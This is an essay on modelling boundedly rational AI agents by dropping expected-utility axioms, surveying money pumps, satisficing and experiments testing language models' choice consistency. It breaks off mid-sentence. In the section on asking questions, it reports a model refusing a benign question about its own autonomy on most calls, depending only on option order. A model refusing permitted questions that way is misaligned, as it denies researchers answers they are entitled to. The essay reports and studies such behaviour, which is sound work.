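# Modelling boundedly rational AI agents by relaxing the axioms of rational choice

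## The axioms of rational choice and the reasons to relax them

Rational choice theory is the branch of economics and philosophy that studies how an agent's preferences ought to fit together and how the agent ought to act on them. An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. The standard form of the theory, expected utility theory, lets an agent want almost anything and restricts only how its preferences fit together, using four rules called axioms. An agent that obeys all four behaves as though it assigned a number to every outcome and always picked the option with the highest average, weighted by probability.

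AI researchers took this agent from economics and set out to build it. Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, quotes a description of their aim as a "synthetic homo economicus", after the perfectly rational agent of economic theory, but adds that AI systems fall short of it too, because their algorithms run on finite machines. Agents with such limits are usually called boundedly rational. One way to model them, which stays closest to the original theory, is to drop a single axiom and study how an agent that satisfies the others behaves.

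### Four axioms and a theorem

The axioms concern lotteries, which are sets of possible outcomes, each with a probability. A guaranteed outcome counts as a lottery with only one possible outcome.

- Completeness: of any two options the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Between an apple and an orange it has a favourite, or it regards them as exactly equal; "I can't compare them" is ruled out.
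- Transitivity: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C. Tea over coffee and coffee over water means tea over water.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which is preferred. An agent that prefers Rome to Paris also prefers a coin toss between Rome and staying at home to a coin toss between Paris and staying at home.
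- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. If two chocolate bars beat one and one beats none, then some chance of two bars (and otherwise none) is worth exactly one bar for certain.

People dispute all four axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that whether completeness is a demand on an agent depends on what a preference is. If preferences are only dispositions to choose, every agent has complete preferences, since it always chooses something. If they are judgements about what is better, an agent may well have no view on whether teaching two more people to read is better than helping two more people live to sixty.

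Two choices can each sound sensible but together violate Independence. Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), describes someone who takes $1 million for certain over an even chance of $3 million, so as not to risk leaving with nothing. The same person takes a one-in-three chance of $3 million over a two-in-three chance of $1 million, because now both options carry that risk. But the second pair of lotteries only adds to the first a one-in-three chance that the prize is cancelled, whichever lottery the person picks. Independence therefore requires someone who prefers the $1 million lottery in the first pair to prefer it in the second.

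Preferences about extreme outcomes seem to violate the continuity axiom. Many people say that no chance of death, however small, would be worth $10. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 note.

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved what the four axioms add up to. Write u(o) for a number, the utility, attached to outcome o. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

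EU = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

By the theorem, an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u such that the agent likes one lottery at least as much as another exactly when the first has at least as high an expected utility. The function is unique up to the choice of a zero point and a unit, so a·u + b, with a positive, represents the same preferences. The theorem also assumes that the agent has preferences over every mixture of the lotteries it faces, and that it treats a lottery whose prizes are further lotteries as equal to the single lottery with the same overall odds.

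Suppose an agent's utilities for A, B and C are 1, 0.6 and 0. An even chance of A or C has expected utility 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, which is less than 0.6, so the agent chooses B. If the chance of A rises to 0.6, the agent is indifferent, and above that it takes the gamble. The utility of 0.6 means only that the agent is indifferent at that probability, not that B brings 60% as much pleasure as A. Rescaling the utilities to 15, 11 and 5 does not change the choice, because the even gamble then has expected utility 10, which is still less than B's 11. The ranking of A over B over C is not enough to determine the choice, however, since an agent with the same ranking but a utility of 0.4 for B on the original scale would take the even gamble.

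We can see from the same numbers why averaging utilities satisfies independence. Mixing each option half and half with C halves its average utility, from 0.6 to 0.3 for B and from 0.5 to 0.25 for the gamble, so B still ranks higher.

The theorem is about an agent's preferences. An agent that satisfies the axioms acts *as if* it were maximising expected utility, but it need not store any utilities. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that the theory specifies which acts an agent should choose but not the process that leads to the choice, so habits and rules of thumb can be good ways of maximising expected utility. A table of memorised answers would also work if the answers were right. Conversely, a program that multiplies probabilities by utilities before every move can still break the axioms, for instance because it runs out of time halfway through the calculation.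 Finding a utility function in an AI system's code therefore doesn't show that the system satisfies the axioms.

Whether an agent's choices break an axiom depends on which outcomes count as different. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A looks intransitive, but the cycle disappears if "A when the alternative was B" and "A when the alternative was C" are treated as different outcomes. Gustafsson points out that without a limit on such distinctions, every sequence of choices would count as rational, and proposes to treat two outcomes as different only where an agent may rationally care about the difference. A modeller can more simply fix the list of outcomes before looking at the choices.

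### Money pumps and choosing over time

The best-known argument for obeying the axioms is that violating them can expose an agent to a money pump, a series of trades, each of which the agent's preferences allow, that leaves it worse off for certain.

The agent with the cycle prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each time strongly enough to pay 1 for the item it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers it C in return for A and a fee of 1, then B for C and finally A for B, each for the same fee. The agent accepts all three trades, so it holds A again but is 3 poorer, and the trader can repeat the sequence.

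Such cycles can arise naturally. Gustafsson imagines a scholar choosing between a full professorship at $5,000, an associate post at $5,500 and an assistant post at $6,000. The scholar prefers the more prestigious of two neighbouring ranks, because the difference in pay is small, but prefers the assistant post to the full professorship because it pays so much more. If a dean charges $20 for each change of contract, the scholar pays $60 for three changes and ends up with the original contract.

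Whether the pump works depends on which of three main ways the agent uses to handle future choices. A naive agent starts on whichever plan looks best now and re-plans at each step, without considering whether it will stick to the plan. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and works backwards from them. A resolute agent makes a plan at the start and keeps to it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the first two with Ulysses, who wants to hear the sirens and then sail home. A naive Ulysses approaches unbound, intending to sail on, but stays on the island for good. A sophisticated Ulysses foresees this and has the crew tie him to the mast, which is his second choice but the best result he can bring about.

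Being naive does not protect an agent from the trader. A naive agent may plan to end up with B and pay for two trades to get it. When it re-plans, keeping A for free is no longer on the menu (the options open to it at that moment), and it prefers paying once more for A to staying with B.

The sophisticated agent does escape. It foresees that at the third offer it would pay to swap B for A, so accepting the second offer would leave it with A and 3 poorer, while refusing would leave it with C and 1 poorer. It prefers to keep C, so it will refuse the second offer. The first offer is then a choice between keeping A and getting C for a fee of 1, and the agent accepts because it prefers C to A even after paying the fee.

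Unfortunately for this agent, the trader can rearrange the offers. In what Gustafsson calls the Upfront Money Pump, the trader first offers to go away for a fee of 1, leaving the agent with A. If the agent refuses, it may swap A for B at no charge. If it refuses again, it may swap A for C at no charge. The sophisticated agent works backwards:

1. At the last offer it would take C, which it prefers to A.
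2. The middle offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and it would take B.
3. The opening offer is therefore a choice between B and A minus the fee, and it prefers A even at that price. It pays.

Three refusals would have left it with A for nothing. So foresight defeats one particular pump, and the cycle stays exploitable.

The Upfront Money Pump is forcing, meaning that at every step the agent prefers the option the trader wants it to take. A non-forcing pump is weaker because at least one step is merely permitted by the agent's preferences, so an exploiter can't rely on the agent taking it. Suppose an agent has a preferential gap between A and B: it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them, so a fee of 1 need not settle the choice. Its preferences allow it to swap A for B, and then B for A minus 1. But it may decline the second trade, in which case the trader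 has only swapped one item for another.

The resolute agent has the simplest defence. It decides at the outset to refuse every offer, follows that plan, and keeps A. Gustafsson rejects this defence. At the last step the agent prefers C to A, with nothing else at stake, but takes A because of its earlier decision. If it really prefers C, keeping A is irrational. If making the plan changed its preferences, it escaped by giving up the cyclic preferences that the defence was meant to protect. If the plan physically stopped it from deviating, it had an extra option at the start, binding itself, which was not part of the original problem.

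That last reply seems less damaging for software than for people. Part of Gustafsson's case is that people who have made a plan can still depart from it, but a programmer can prevent a program from doing so. An agent that can't depart from its plan still faces a different decision problem from one that can. Preferences alone therefore don't make an agent resolute, and the designer has to do the extra work of building that in.

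An agent is dynamically consistent if a plan it judges best now is still the one it judges best when the time comes to act on it. For such an agent, the three ways of choosing lead to the same choices. The economist Peter Hammond showed that, among sophisticated choosers, only agents that maximise expected utility and update their beliefs by the rules of probability can count on carrying out whichever plan looks best at the start. Defenders of other theories reject either Hammond's definition of consistency or the assumption that agents should choose in the sophisticated way.

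Gustafsson argues that money pumps establish completeness, transitivity and independence as requirements of rationality. For continuity there is only something close to a pump, in which the agent pays a fixed sum for an arbitrarily small change in the odds. All of these arguments depend on the premise that preferences are irrational if they lead to exploitation in any possible situation, however unlikely, and an engineer has no obvious reason to accept it. Gustafsson says he is not trying to show that cyclic preferences tend to have bad effects. An AI agent that never meets a trader who knows its preferences loses nothing to the Upfront Money Pump. The vulnerability is real, but how much an agent would lose in practice is an empirical question.

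### Three reasons to give an axiom up

The oldest reason to relax the axioms is that the agent cannot do what they require. Herbert Simon made this case in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), after a 1953 draft in which he set out to model choice for "organisms of limited computational ability". He observed that the classical theory makes severe demands on the agent, who must know exactly which outcomes each option could have, attach a pay-off to every outcome, rank all the pay-offs in a single order, and either know what will happen or have definite probabilities for it. Simon found a "complete lack of evidence" that people can or do perform these computations in situations of any complexity.

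Computers run into the same wall, only further out. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* considers a robot with beliefs and desires about just 50 independent yes-or-no facts. There are 2⁵⁰ ways those facts could turn out, about 1.1 quadrillion, and without some simplifying assumption the robot has to store a probability and a utility for each. (The theory also presupposes logical omniscience, the assumption that an agent already knows every logical and mathematical consequence of what it believes.)

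Simon proposed that an agent look for a good enough option instead of the best one. Pay-offs take two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. The agent examines options one after another and takes the first whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. It raises its standard if such options are easy to find and lowers it if they are scarce. Simon tried something similar on two chess positions. Sixteen moves, eight a side, allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations, but a search for clearly winning positions needed to consider fewer than 100.

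This rule requires one evaluation for each option examined, up to the first success. If the search succeeds, the agent gets a satisfactory outcome, but there is no guarantee that it will succeed or that nothing better was available. Which axioms the rule breaks depends on the version. With a single two-valued pay-off, the agent can still rank all certain outcomes, though very coarsely. Read as a preference over lotteries, however, the rule breaks independence. It ranks a certain success above a certain failure, but ranks an even chance of success or failure no higher than certain failure, since neither is sure to satisfy. Simon also allowed for pay-offs with several components, such as the salary, climate and prestige of a job, with no common scale to weigh them on. That version also breaks completeness.

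Simon hoped that the model would have both normative and descriptive value, and that it might also suggest new designs for computers. The label "bounded rationality" has since spread to all of these uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* applies it to descriptive, normative and prescriptive accounts. Distinguishing these uses is helpful because a modeller may drop an axiom for reasons unrelated to computing limits.

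One such modeller wants only to describe what agents do. Expected utility theory has well-known failures as an account of human choice, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* covers several of the proposed alternatives. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether the behaviour is sensible or what causes it. An agent may break independence because it is short of time, because it learned from people who break it, or for no reason that anyone can find.

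The remaining reason to relax an axiom is that the designer wants the agent to violate it. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, remark that developers seldom aim for as much rationality as possible and often want some irrationality. For example, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, drop continuity for the sake of safety. They introduce an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe one. Mixing the better of two safe outcomes with this catastrophe gives a lottery that is worse than the other safe outcome at any risk above zero and better at zero risk. Continuity requires some level of risk at which the two are equally good, and here there is none. The agent's designers drop the axiom because they don't want it to trade safety against reward, not because it lacks the computing power to do so.

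Each reason for relaxing the axioms implies a different test of success, and a model can pass one test and fail the others. Simon illustrates his rule with a house seller who takes the first offer above $15,000.

The rule succeeds as a description if it predicts which offers sellers accept, whether or not they could have got more. Its predictions must also hold for sellers whose choices the modeller did not use to set the threshold.

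As a remedy for limited computing power, it succeeds if the seller does well for the effort spent. For comparison, Simon worked out the ideal rule, which is to accept any offer above what the house would fetch on average if it stayed on the market and the seller kept choosing optimally. A seller who must sell by tomorrow and expects to get $14,000 then should accept anything above $14,000 today. To apply this rule over many days, the seller needs to know the distribution of offers on every later day, which hardly any seller does. It is therefore fairer to compare the seller's rule with others that the same seller could run on the same information. Computer scientists later made this idea precise as bounded optimality.

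A designer might give the rule to a software agent whose owner wants it to stop at "enough" rather than haggle for the last dollar. The design succeeds if the agent stops even in situations its designers didn't test, and if stopping has no side effects worse than the haggling.

Evidence of a money pump counts differently under each of these tests. If real agents do hand over the money, predicting the loss makes a descriptive model more accurate. For an agent short of computing power, the loss is one disadvantage among several, and may be worth accepting if clever traders are rare and the savings in computation are large. The standard is strictest for a designer, because anyone who deliberately builds in a violation also builds in whatever weakness comes with it. The designer should be able to show that the pump is non-forcing, that the agent's way of choosing over time blocks it, or that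 the agent will never meet the trader.

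## Testing which axioms an agent breaks

Before dropping an axiom, a modeller needs evidence that the agent violates it. Psychologists and economists have collected such evidence on people since the 1950s. Researchers now ask language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the same kinds of questions.

An axiom covers every lottery an agent could face, and an experiment yields at most some thousands of choices, but those choices can still be tested against the axiom. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) draws on theorems that state everything a standard of rationality implies for a finite set of choices. If the choices pass a check based on these theorems, no further test of the same choices can show them to be irrational by that standard. The check needs only the agent's choices, not a set of correct answers, but it doesn't measure whether the agent's goals are good.

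### Asking the questions

The usual test is to take a short list of options and ask the agent to choose from every pair. Five options make 10 pairs and seven make 21. The list should make a violation plausible, since almost any agent will choose consistently among $1, $2 and $3. The psychologist Amos Tversky designed a popular set of lotteries in 1969. They run from a 7/24 chance of $5.00, through an 8/24 chance of $4.75, to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Neighbouring lotteries have nearly the same odds, so the agent may choose the bigger prize. The odds differ much more between the first and last lotteries, so there the agent may choose the better odds. If it does so after choosing the bigger prize in every neighbouring pair, its choices form a cycle.

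Researchers need to ask each question many times, each in a fresh conversation, because a language model normally picks its next token at random from a probability distribution, so its answer may vary. Some developers let researchers read that distribution, in which case a single query gives the exact probability that the model answers "1" rather than "2".

Every question should also appear in both orders, and the two orders need separate analysis. Suppose a model always picks whichever option comes first. If the experimenter always lists A before B, and both before C, the model will seem to consistently rank A over B over C. Averaging the two orders also hides the problem, because every choice probability is then 0.5, which looks like indifference.

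Wording can matter as much as order. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, asked about a single lottery in 37 rewordings that kept its content, and in 31 versions with an extra sentence that shouldn't matter, such as a note that a financial adviser will review the answer. The person the agent is choosing for should stay the same across versions, because there can be good reasons to choose differently for someone else. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 valued a lottery worth 10 game tokens on average the same as 9.6 tokens for certain when it played for itself, but the same as only 7.8 when it played for a human.

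Refusals belong in the data too. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused a question about its own autonomy on 89% of calls when the lottery came first and on 1% when the sure option came first. Discarding the refusals would skew the sample heavily toward calls that put the sure option first.

### Independence, completeness and continuity

The classic test of independence is a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In dollars, they are:

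- Choice 1: $1 million for certain, or an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing.
- Choice 2: an 11% chance of $1 million and otherwise nothing, or a 10% chance of $5 million and otherwise nothing.

Many people take the certain $1 million in Choice 1 and the chance of $5 million in Choice 2, but no utilities can produce both answers. If the utility of nothing is 0, the answer to Choice 1 means that u($1m) > 0.89u($1m) + 0.10u($5m), which simplifies to 0.11u($1m) > 0.10u($5m). The answer to Choice 2 means that 0.10u($5m) > 0.11u($1m), which contradicts this. The two choices differ only in an 89% chance that brings $1 million under both options in Choice 1 and nothing under both options in Choice 2. The pair of answers therefore breaks the independence axiom, under which a part that both options share shouldn't affect the choice.

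An agent that makes mistakes will sometimes give this pair of answers by accident. But if mistakes are equally likely in both choices, it will give the mirror image (the risky option first, then the safer one) just as often. We can therefore infer a real violation if Allais's pattern is much more common than its mirror image.

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on each of the four axioms. Its independence test is easier than Allais's. In the paper's example, the model chooses between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases, and is prompted to maximise its monetary gain. The first option is never worse and sometimes better, so even a person who violates independence on Allais's pair would pass. The test can therefore reveal confusion, but it provides little evidence that a model that passes satisfies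 independence.

Incompleteness is harder to observe, because an agent that has to answer will always choose something. The standard test is to improve one option slightly. Suppose an agent picks a trip to Rome over a trip to Paris half the time. If it is indifferent, adding $10 to the Rome trip should tip it towards Rome. If it has a preferential gap, it may still split evenly between Rome plus $10 and Paris, even though it reliably takes Rome plus $10 over plain Rome, which shows that it notices the $10. In the usual models of noisy choice, where the odds depend only on the difference in value, an indifferent agent that takes Rome plus $10 over plain Rome 95% of the time will take it over Paris equally often.

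An even split between Rome and Paris that persists after $10 is added to one option still doesn't prove that the agent's preferences are incomplete. An agent that strongly favours Rome on some occasions and Paris on others would produce the same split, even though its preferences are complete on every occasion. One follow-up is to ask whether the agent would pay a little to choose for itself instead of letting a coin decide. An agent with fluctuating tastes should say yes every time.

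Tak and colleagues tested completeness by asking each question twice with the order of the options swapped (for instance, $100 today or $105 tomorrow). They counted a violation if the answer changed or if the model called the options incomparable. This test mostly measures position bias. A model that couldn't compare the options would still pass if it happened to pick the $100 both times.

Their continuity test offered a choice between a sure $20 and a lottery that paid either $30 or $10, with the chance of $30 rising from 0% to 100% in steps of five percentage points. A model passed if it switched between the options only once. But an agent that violates continuity can also pass. If it saw the $10 outcome as a catastrophe and refused any chance of it, it would choose the sure $20 at every step up to 95% and the lottery at 100%, switching only once. Andrews notes that continuity places no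 restriction on preferences over a finite set of options. Testing a range of probabilities can detect erratic answers, and finer steps near 100% can show how small a risk the agent still refuses, but no number of steps can establish that it would refuse every risk.

### Telling a cycle from noise

A simple test of transitivity asks an agent to choose within each pair from a triple of options and looks for a cycle. If the agent's answers vary when the questions are repeated, a cycle in its majority choices doesn't prove that its preferences are intransitive. *Transitivity of Preferences*, by Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, describes a student who repeatedly offers his adviser a choice of two meeting places. Out of 30 offers of each pair, she picks the alumni centre over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times.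 These majority choices form a cycle, but her ranking on any given day is transitive. She always picks the place nearest to where she is teaching, and she teaches in a different building on each of three days.

There are two main ways to allow for varying answers, and each leads to its own test.

The adviser fails the majority test, which psychologists call weak stochastic transitivity. The test suits an agent that has one fixed ranking and errs at most half the time on any pair. If such an agent picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it must pick A over C at least half the time.

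The mixture test fits an agent that never slips but may draw a different ranking each time it chooses. Write P(A,B) for the probability that it picks A when offered A and B. A single ranking can make at most two of the statements "A is above B", "B is above C" and "C is above A" true, because all three together would be a cycle. Averaging over any mixture of rankings therefore gives

P(A,B) + P(B,C) + P(C,A) ≤ 2

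The adviser's probabilities are two-thirds each, so her sum is exactly 2 and she just passes.

Now suppose the three probabilities are 0.6 each, so they sum to 1.8. The majority choices form a cycle, which a mixture of rankings can explain but a fixed ranking with occasional slips can't. For example, suppose that 80% of the time the agent uses one of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, chosen with equal probability, and 20% of the time it uses one of their reversals (CBA, ACB and BAC), also chosen with equal probability. A is above B in two of the original rankings and one of the reversals, so P(A,B) = 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6. The other two probabilities are also 0.6.

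At 0.7 each, the sum is 2.1, which is above the limit, so no mixture of consistent rankings could produce it. Slips that are equally likely on every pair can't explain it either, since they pull the sum down towards 1.5. This gives a modeller reason to consider the models built for cycles, which a later section describes.

An agent can also pass the majority test and fail the mixture test. Regenwetter and colleagues describe a second adviser who picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C only 70% of the time. His majority choices rank A first, B second and C third, but the proportions for A over B, B over C and C over A add up to 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, which is above the mixture test's limit of 2. His choices fit a fixed ranking with frequent slips on one pair, but not changing tastes.

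All of this assumes we know the true probabilities, but an experimenter usually sees only frequencies. If each pair is repeated 30 times and each frequency is 0.7, the sum of 2.1 has a standard error of about 0.15, so the true sum could easily be below 2. It takes about 250 repetitions of each pair to put 2.1 two standard errors above the limit of 2. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed many experiments on people and animals, some of them designed to provoke cycles, and found violations of the mixture test about as often as chance alone would produce them.

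The majority test takes little computation because it only checks triples of options. The mixture test takes just as little for up to five options. With six or more, an agent's choices can satisfy the limit on triples even when no mixture of rankings fits them, and the direct method is to search for a mixture among all possible rankings. There are 5,040 rankings of seven options and more than 3.6 million of ten.

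### What experiments on language models have found

The first prominent result came from *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), in which Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 a series of budgets to divide between two goods at changing prices. An agent is inconsistent if, for example, it pays $10 for one bundle when a second would have cost $8, and on another day pays $10 for the second when the first would have cost $8. Economists score consistency with an index that equals 1 for perfect consistency and 0.8 in this example, because the conflict disappears when the budgets are cut to 80%. Andrews reports that GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 in all four domains tested (risk, time, social preferences and food), better than human subjects. However, the tests used only two goods and fairly few budgets, and Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*,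 note that the result is highly sensitive to the prompt's wording.

Models did worse on questions that psychologists had designed to catch people out. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2025) put sixteen such questions to twelve models, 100 times each. The strongest models in the study were GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B, which are all old by now. On the six questions about preferences, expected utility theory counts the typical human answer as irrational. Gemini 1.5 Pro mostly gave that answer on five of them, Claude 3 Opus on four, and GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B on three each. The older Claude 2 did so on only one, so progress seemed to be making models more like people in this respect.

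Whether an agent breaks the axioms can depend on how the modeller lists the outcomes, as one of their questions shows. In one scenario, the model receives $1,000 and chooses between a sure $500 more and an even chance of $1,000 more. In the other, it receives $2,000 and chooses between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. In both, it ends up with either $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure option in the first scenario and gamble in the second. These choices violate expected utility theory if the outcomes are final sums of money, but they are compatible with all four axioms if the modeller lists gains and losses as different outcomes.

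More recent models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Tak and colleagues found that, across several model families, models with this reasoning switched on complied with the axioms more often than those without it. The prompts for independence and continuity told the models to maximise money, so part of the improvement may just be better arithmetic. But in later tasks with no stated goal, the reasoning models still tended to choose the option with the highest expected value. The reasoning can be odd. In one trace, a model choosing between $20 and $30 reasons that an AI can't receive money and concludes that it should answer "Indifferent", but then answers B, the $30.

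The most direct tests of transitivity are in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, where Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 on Tversky's lotteries and similar sets. They showed each pair in both orders and six formats, with ten random seeds, for a total of 60,000 choices. They then ran the majority and mixture tests on every combination of model, lottery set and format. Only 11 of the 600 tests gave substantial evidence of a violation, all in versions that Meta had tuned for conversation. But each test used only 20 answers per pair, too few to detect a mild cycle.

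The same group got very different results when they tested moral judgements. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) showed models two short descriptions of wrongdoing at a time and asked which was morally worse. In one pair, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats and an ambassador jokes abroad about the stupidity of Americans. The descriptions came in six sets, each with one description for each of seven moral principles. The researchers tested five models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick) on every set in two presentation orders, for a total of 60 cases. They switched reasoning off and read the probabilities from each model's first token.

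| Test | Cases passed, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Majority test | 36 |
| Mixture test | 13 |
| One ranking, followed at least 90% of the time on every pair | 8 |

GPT-5.2 did best, passing the majority test in 10 of its 12 cases and the 90% test in six. These results give little support for a stable moral ranking, but the models weren't answering at random. Only 5,040 of the roughly 2.1 million ways to answer 21 paired questions are transitive, so an agent answering at random would almost never pass the majority test.

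The order effects seem more damaging. Swapping which description came first changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, Grok 4.1 Fast ranked physical cruelty worst of the seven wrongs in one order and second-least bad in the other.

### Why lotteries and moral judgements give different results

Mikaelson and colleagues found that newer models choose more steadily between lotteries. They offered fifteen OpenAI models a choice between a sure amount of game tokens and an even chance of 20, and varied the sure amount from 5 to 15 to find the point at which each model switched from the gamble to the sure amount. An agent that considers only expected value switches between 9 and 10, which their method scores as about 9.5. GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49.

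Among the latest models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 hardly moved when the researchers reworded the question or reordered the options. Claude Opus 5 moved by up to 1.46 tokens, depending on whether it saw the sure amounts together or one at a time. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the more stable model, but its numbers are spreads, so a larger number means less stability.)

This study measures attitudes to risk and doesn't test the axioms directly. An agent that switches at 7.57 every time can satisfy all four axioms. Switching at 7.57 under one wording and 9 under another would be evidence that it doesn't. Every lottery in the study also had even odds, so the study has nothing like Allais's pair of choices.

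To find out why the newer models are steadier, Mikaelson and colleagues had two other AI models classify the written reasoning behind thousands of choices. Most of the older models had also worked out the expected values correctly, but then went against them because of the story around the numbers. The newer ones usually ignore the story. Among replies that chose the option with the higher expected value, the share that never engaged with the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 Sol still doesn't always go by expected value. It was neutral about risk at stakes of $10 but gave up about 8% of the expected value to avoid risk at stakes of $10 million.

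Newer models are consistent about lotteries, while models that are only somewhat older often can't rank seven wrongs. The subject matter probably explains part of this difference. The Llama models in the first Missouri study were older than the models in the moral study and also answered without reasoning, yet they rarely violated transitivity on lotteries. Neither age nor the lack of reasoning can therefore fully explain the difference.

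Mikaelson and colleagues offer a more specific explanation, which is that models are consistent when they have one clear rule to apply, whatever the rule is. They found that models also answered very steadily in scenarios where a bad result had a stated and drastic consequence, such as a bridge closing or a bank being seized. In those scenarios the models avoided risk and ignored expected value under every wording. Their answers were unstable when the prompt didn't establish whether to maximise a quantity or be cautious. Comparing cruelty to cats with disloyalty to one's country also gives a model no clear rule to apply.

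But the methods also differ in ways that make the moral test harder to pass. Song and colleagues merged the two presentation orders and counted a violation only when the evidence was substantial. Wasson and colleagues kept the orders apart and had exact probabilities, so they counted any breach. When they averaged each model's probabilities over all sets and orders, four of the five models passed both the majority test and the mixture test, but the resulting rankings matched none of the rankings from individual sets. Pooling can therefore produce a consistent ranking that the model doesn't show in any single set of choices.

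The same caution applies to studies that fit a single utility scale to a model's choices. *Utility Engineering* (Andrews, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models largely satisfy the axioms of expected utility. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices about religions, animals, countries and policies, which predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting. The models also passed checks for transitivity. This casts doubt on the idea that models can be consistent only about numbers. But a 94.4% success rate means an average of 1.2 mispredicted choices in every 21, and a single choice that goes against a ranking can be enough to create a cycle. The same model could therefore look coherent in this study and fail the majority test in Wasson and colleagues' design.

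The choice of models matters too. GPT-5.2 clearly beat the other four on moral judgements, and Wasson and colleagues leave open whether reasoning would have improved the results. I can't say with confidence how much each cause contributes, but the differences in method look large enough to explain a good part of the gap. Separating the causes would take an experiment that gives the same reasoning models both lotteries and moral questions, keeps the orders separate, and scores both with the same test.

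### Do stated choices predict actions?

Almost all of these experiments ask models about hypothetical choices with no consequences. People often act differently from how they say they would, and so do language models. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), models first rated how much they trusted a human expert and an algorithm, then had to pick one in an incentivised choice. All but two of the models leaned towards the human in one task and the algorithm in the other. The typical model favoured the human 2.6 times as often in its ratings as in its choices, though the models tested were older ones, from the Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 generation.

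A model's answers about preferences can conflict even when it takes no action. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a person would pay for various items and how much to swap one item for another. The price of a swap should equal the difference between the two items' prices. The models' answers departed so far from this rule that no single utility function could summarise them.

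One remedy is to make the model carry out the task it chooses. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) did this with twenty models and found that their preferences were similar. Similar preferences aren't necessarily transitive, but the same set-up would work for testing transitivity, by offering a model each pair from a set of three tasks.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, went further and attached gains and losses to real work. They offered models a series of nine contracts to solve programming tasks, paying $1 for success and charging $1 for failure, and asked for an estimated chance of success each time. They picked the tasks so that the model could solve about half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. Under expected utility theory, a model facing these fixed stakes should accept whenever its estimate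 is above some cut-off, which is 50% for a risk-neutral agent. They found that the models' decisions did fit the theory, given their own estimates. But every model's estimates were overconfident, and many models kept accepting contracts that they would fail.

The bad contracts resulted from these models' mistaken beliefs about their own abilities. Someone who saw only the contracts might have concluded that the models break an axiom and chosen a theory of choice that relaxes it. Experimenters should therefore record an agent's probability estimates as well as its choices. The estimates will also matter for inferring the agent's goals from its behaviour.

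## Allowing incomplete preferences

An agent has incomplete preferences if it has a preferential gap between at least one pair of options. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a utility theory for such agents. He found completeness harder to accept than the other axioms. Like some of the other axioms, it describes people inaccurately, but he thought it also fails as an ideal, since a rational person may have no view about some pairs of lotteries.

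Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, review evidence that people often have no settled preference. In one experiment, subjects compared a programme that would clean a polluted beach completely for $750,000 a year with one that would clean it partly for $250,000. Among subjects asked to choose between them, 48% chose the complete clean-up. Other subjects filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally good, and only 12% of their answers implied a preference for the complete clean-up. People whose preferences don't rank the two programmes could easily answer this way, but so could people with two complete rankings, one for each type of question.

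A missing preference in a model can also reflect something the modeller doesn't know. Some decision aids keep every ranking that fits a person's answers so far, and treat one option as better than another only if all those rankings agree. The gaps this leaves shrink as the person answers more questions, whereas gaps in an agent's own preferences remain however much the modeller learns.

### Several utility functions that must agree

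The standard model replaces the single utility function with a set of them. The agent likes X at least as much as Y if and only if

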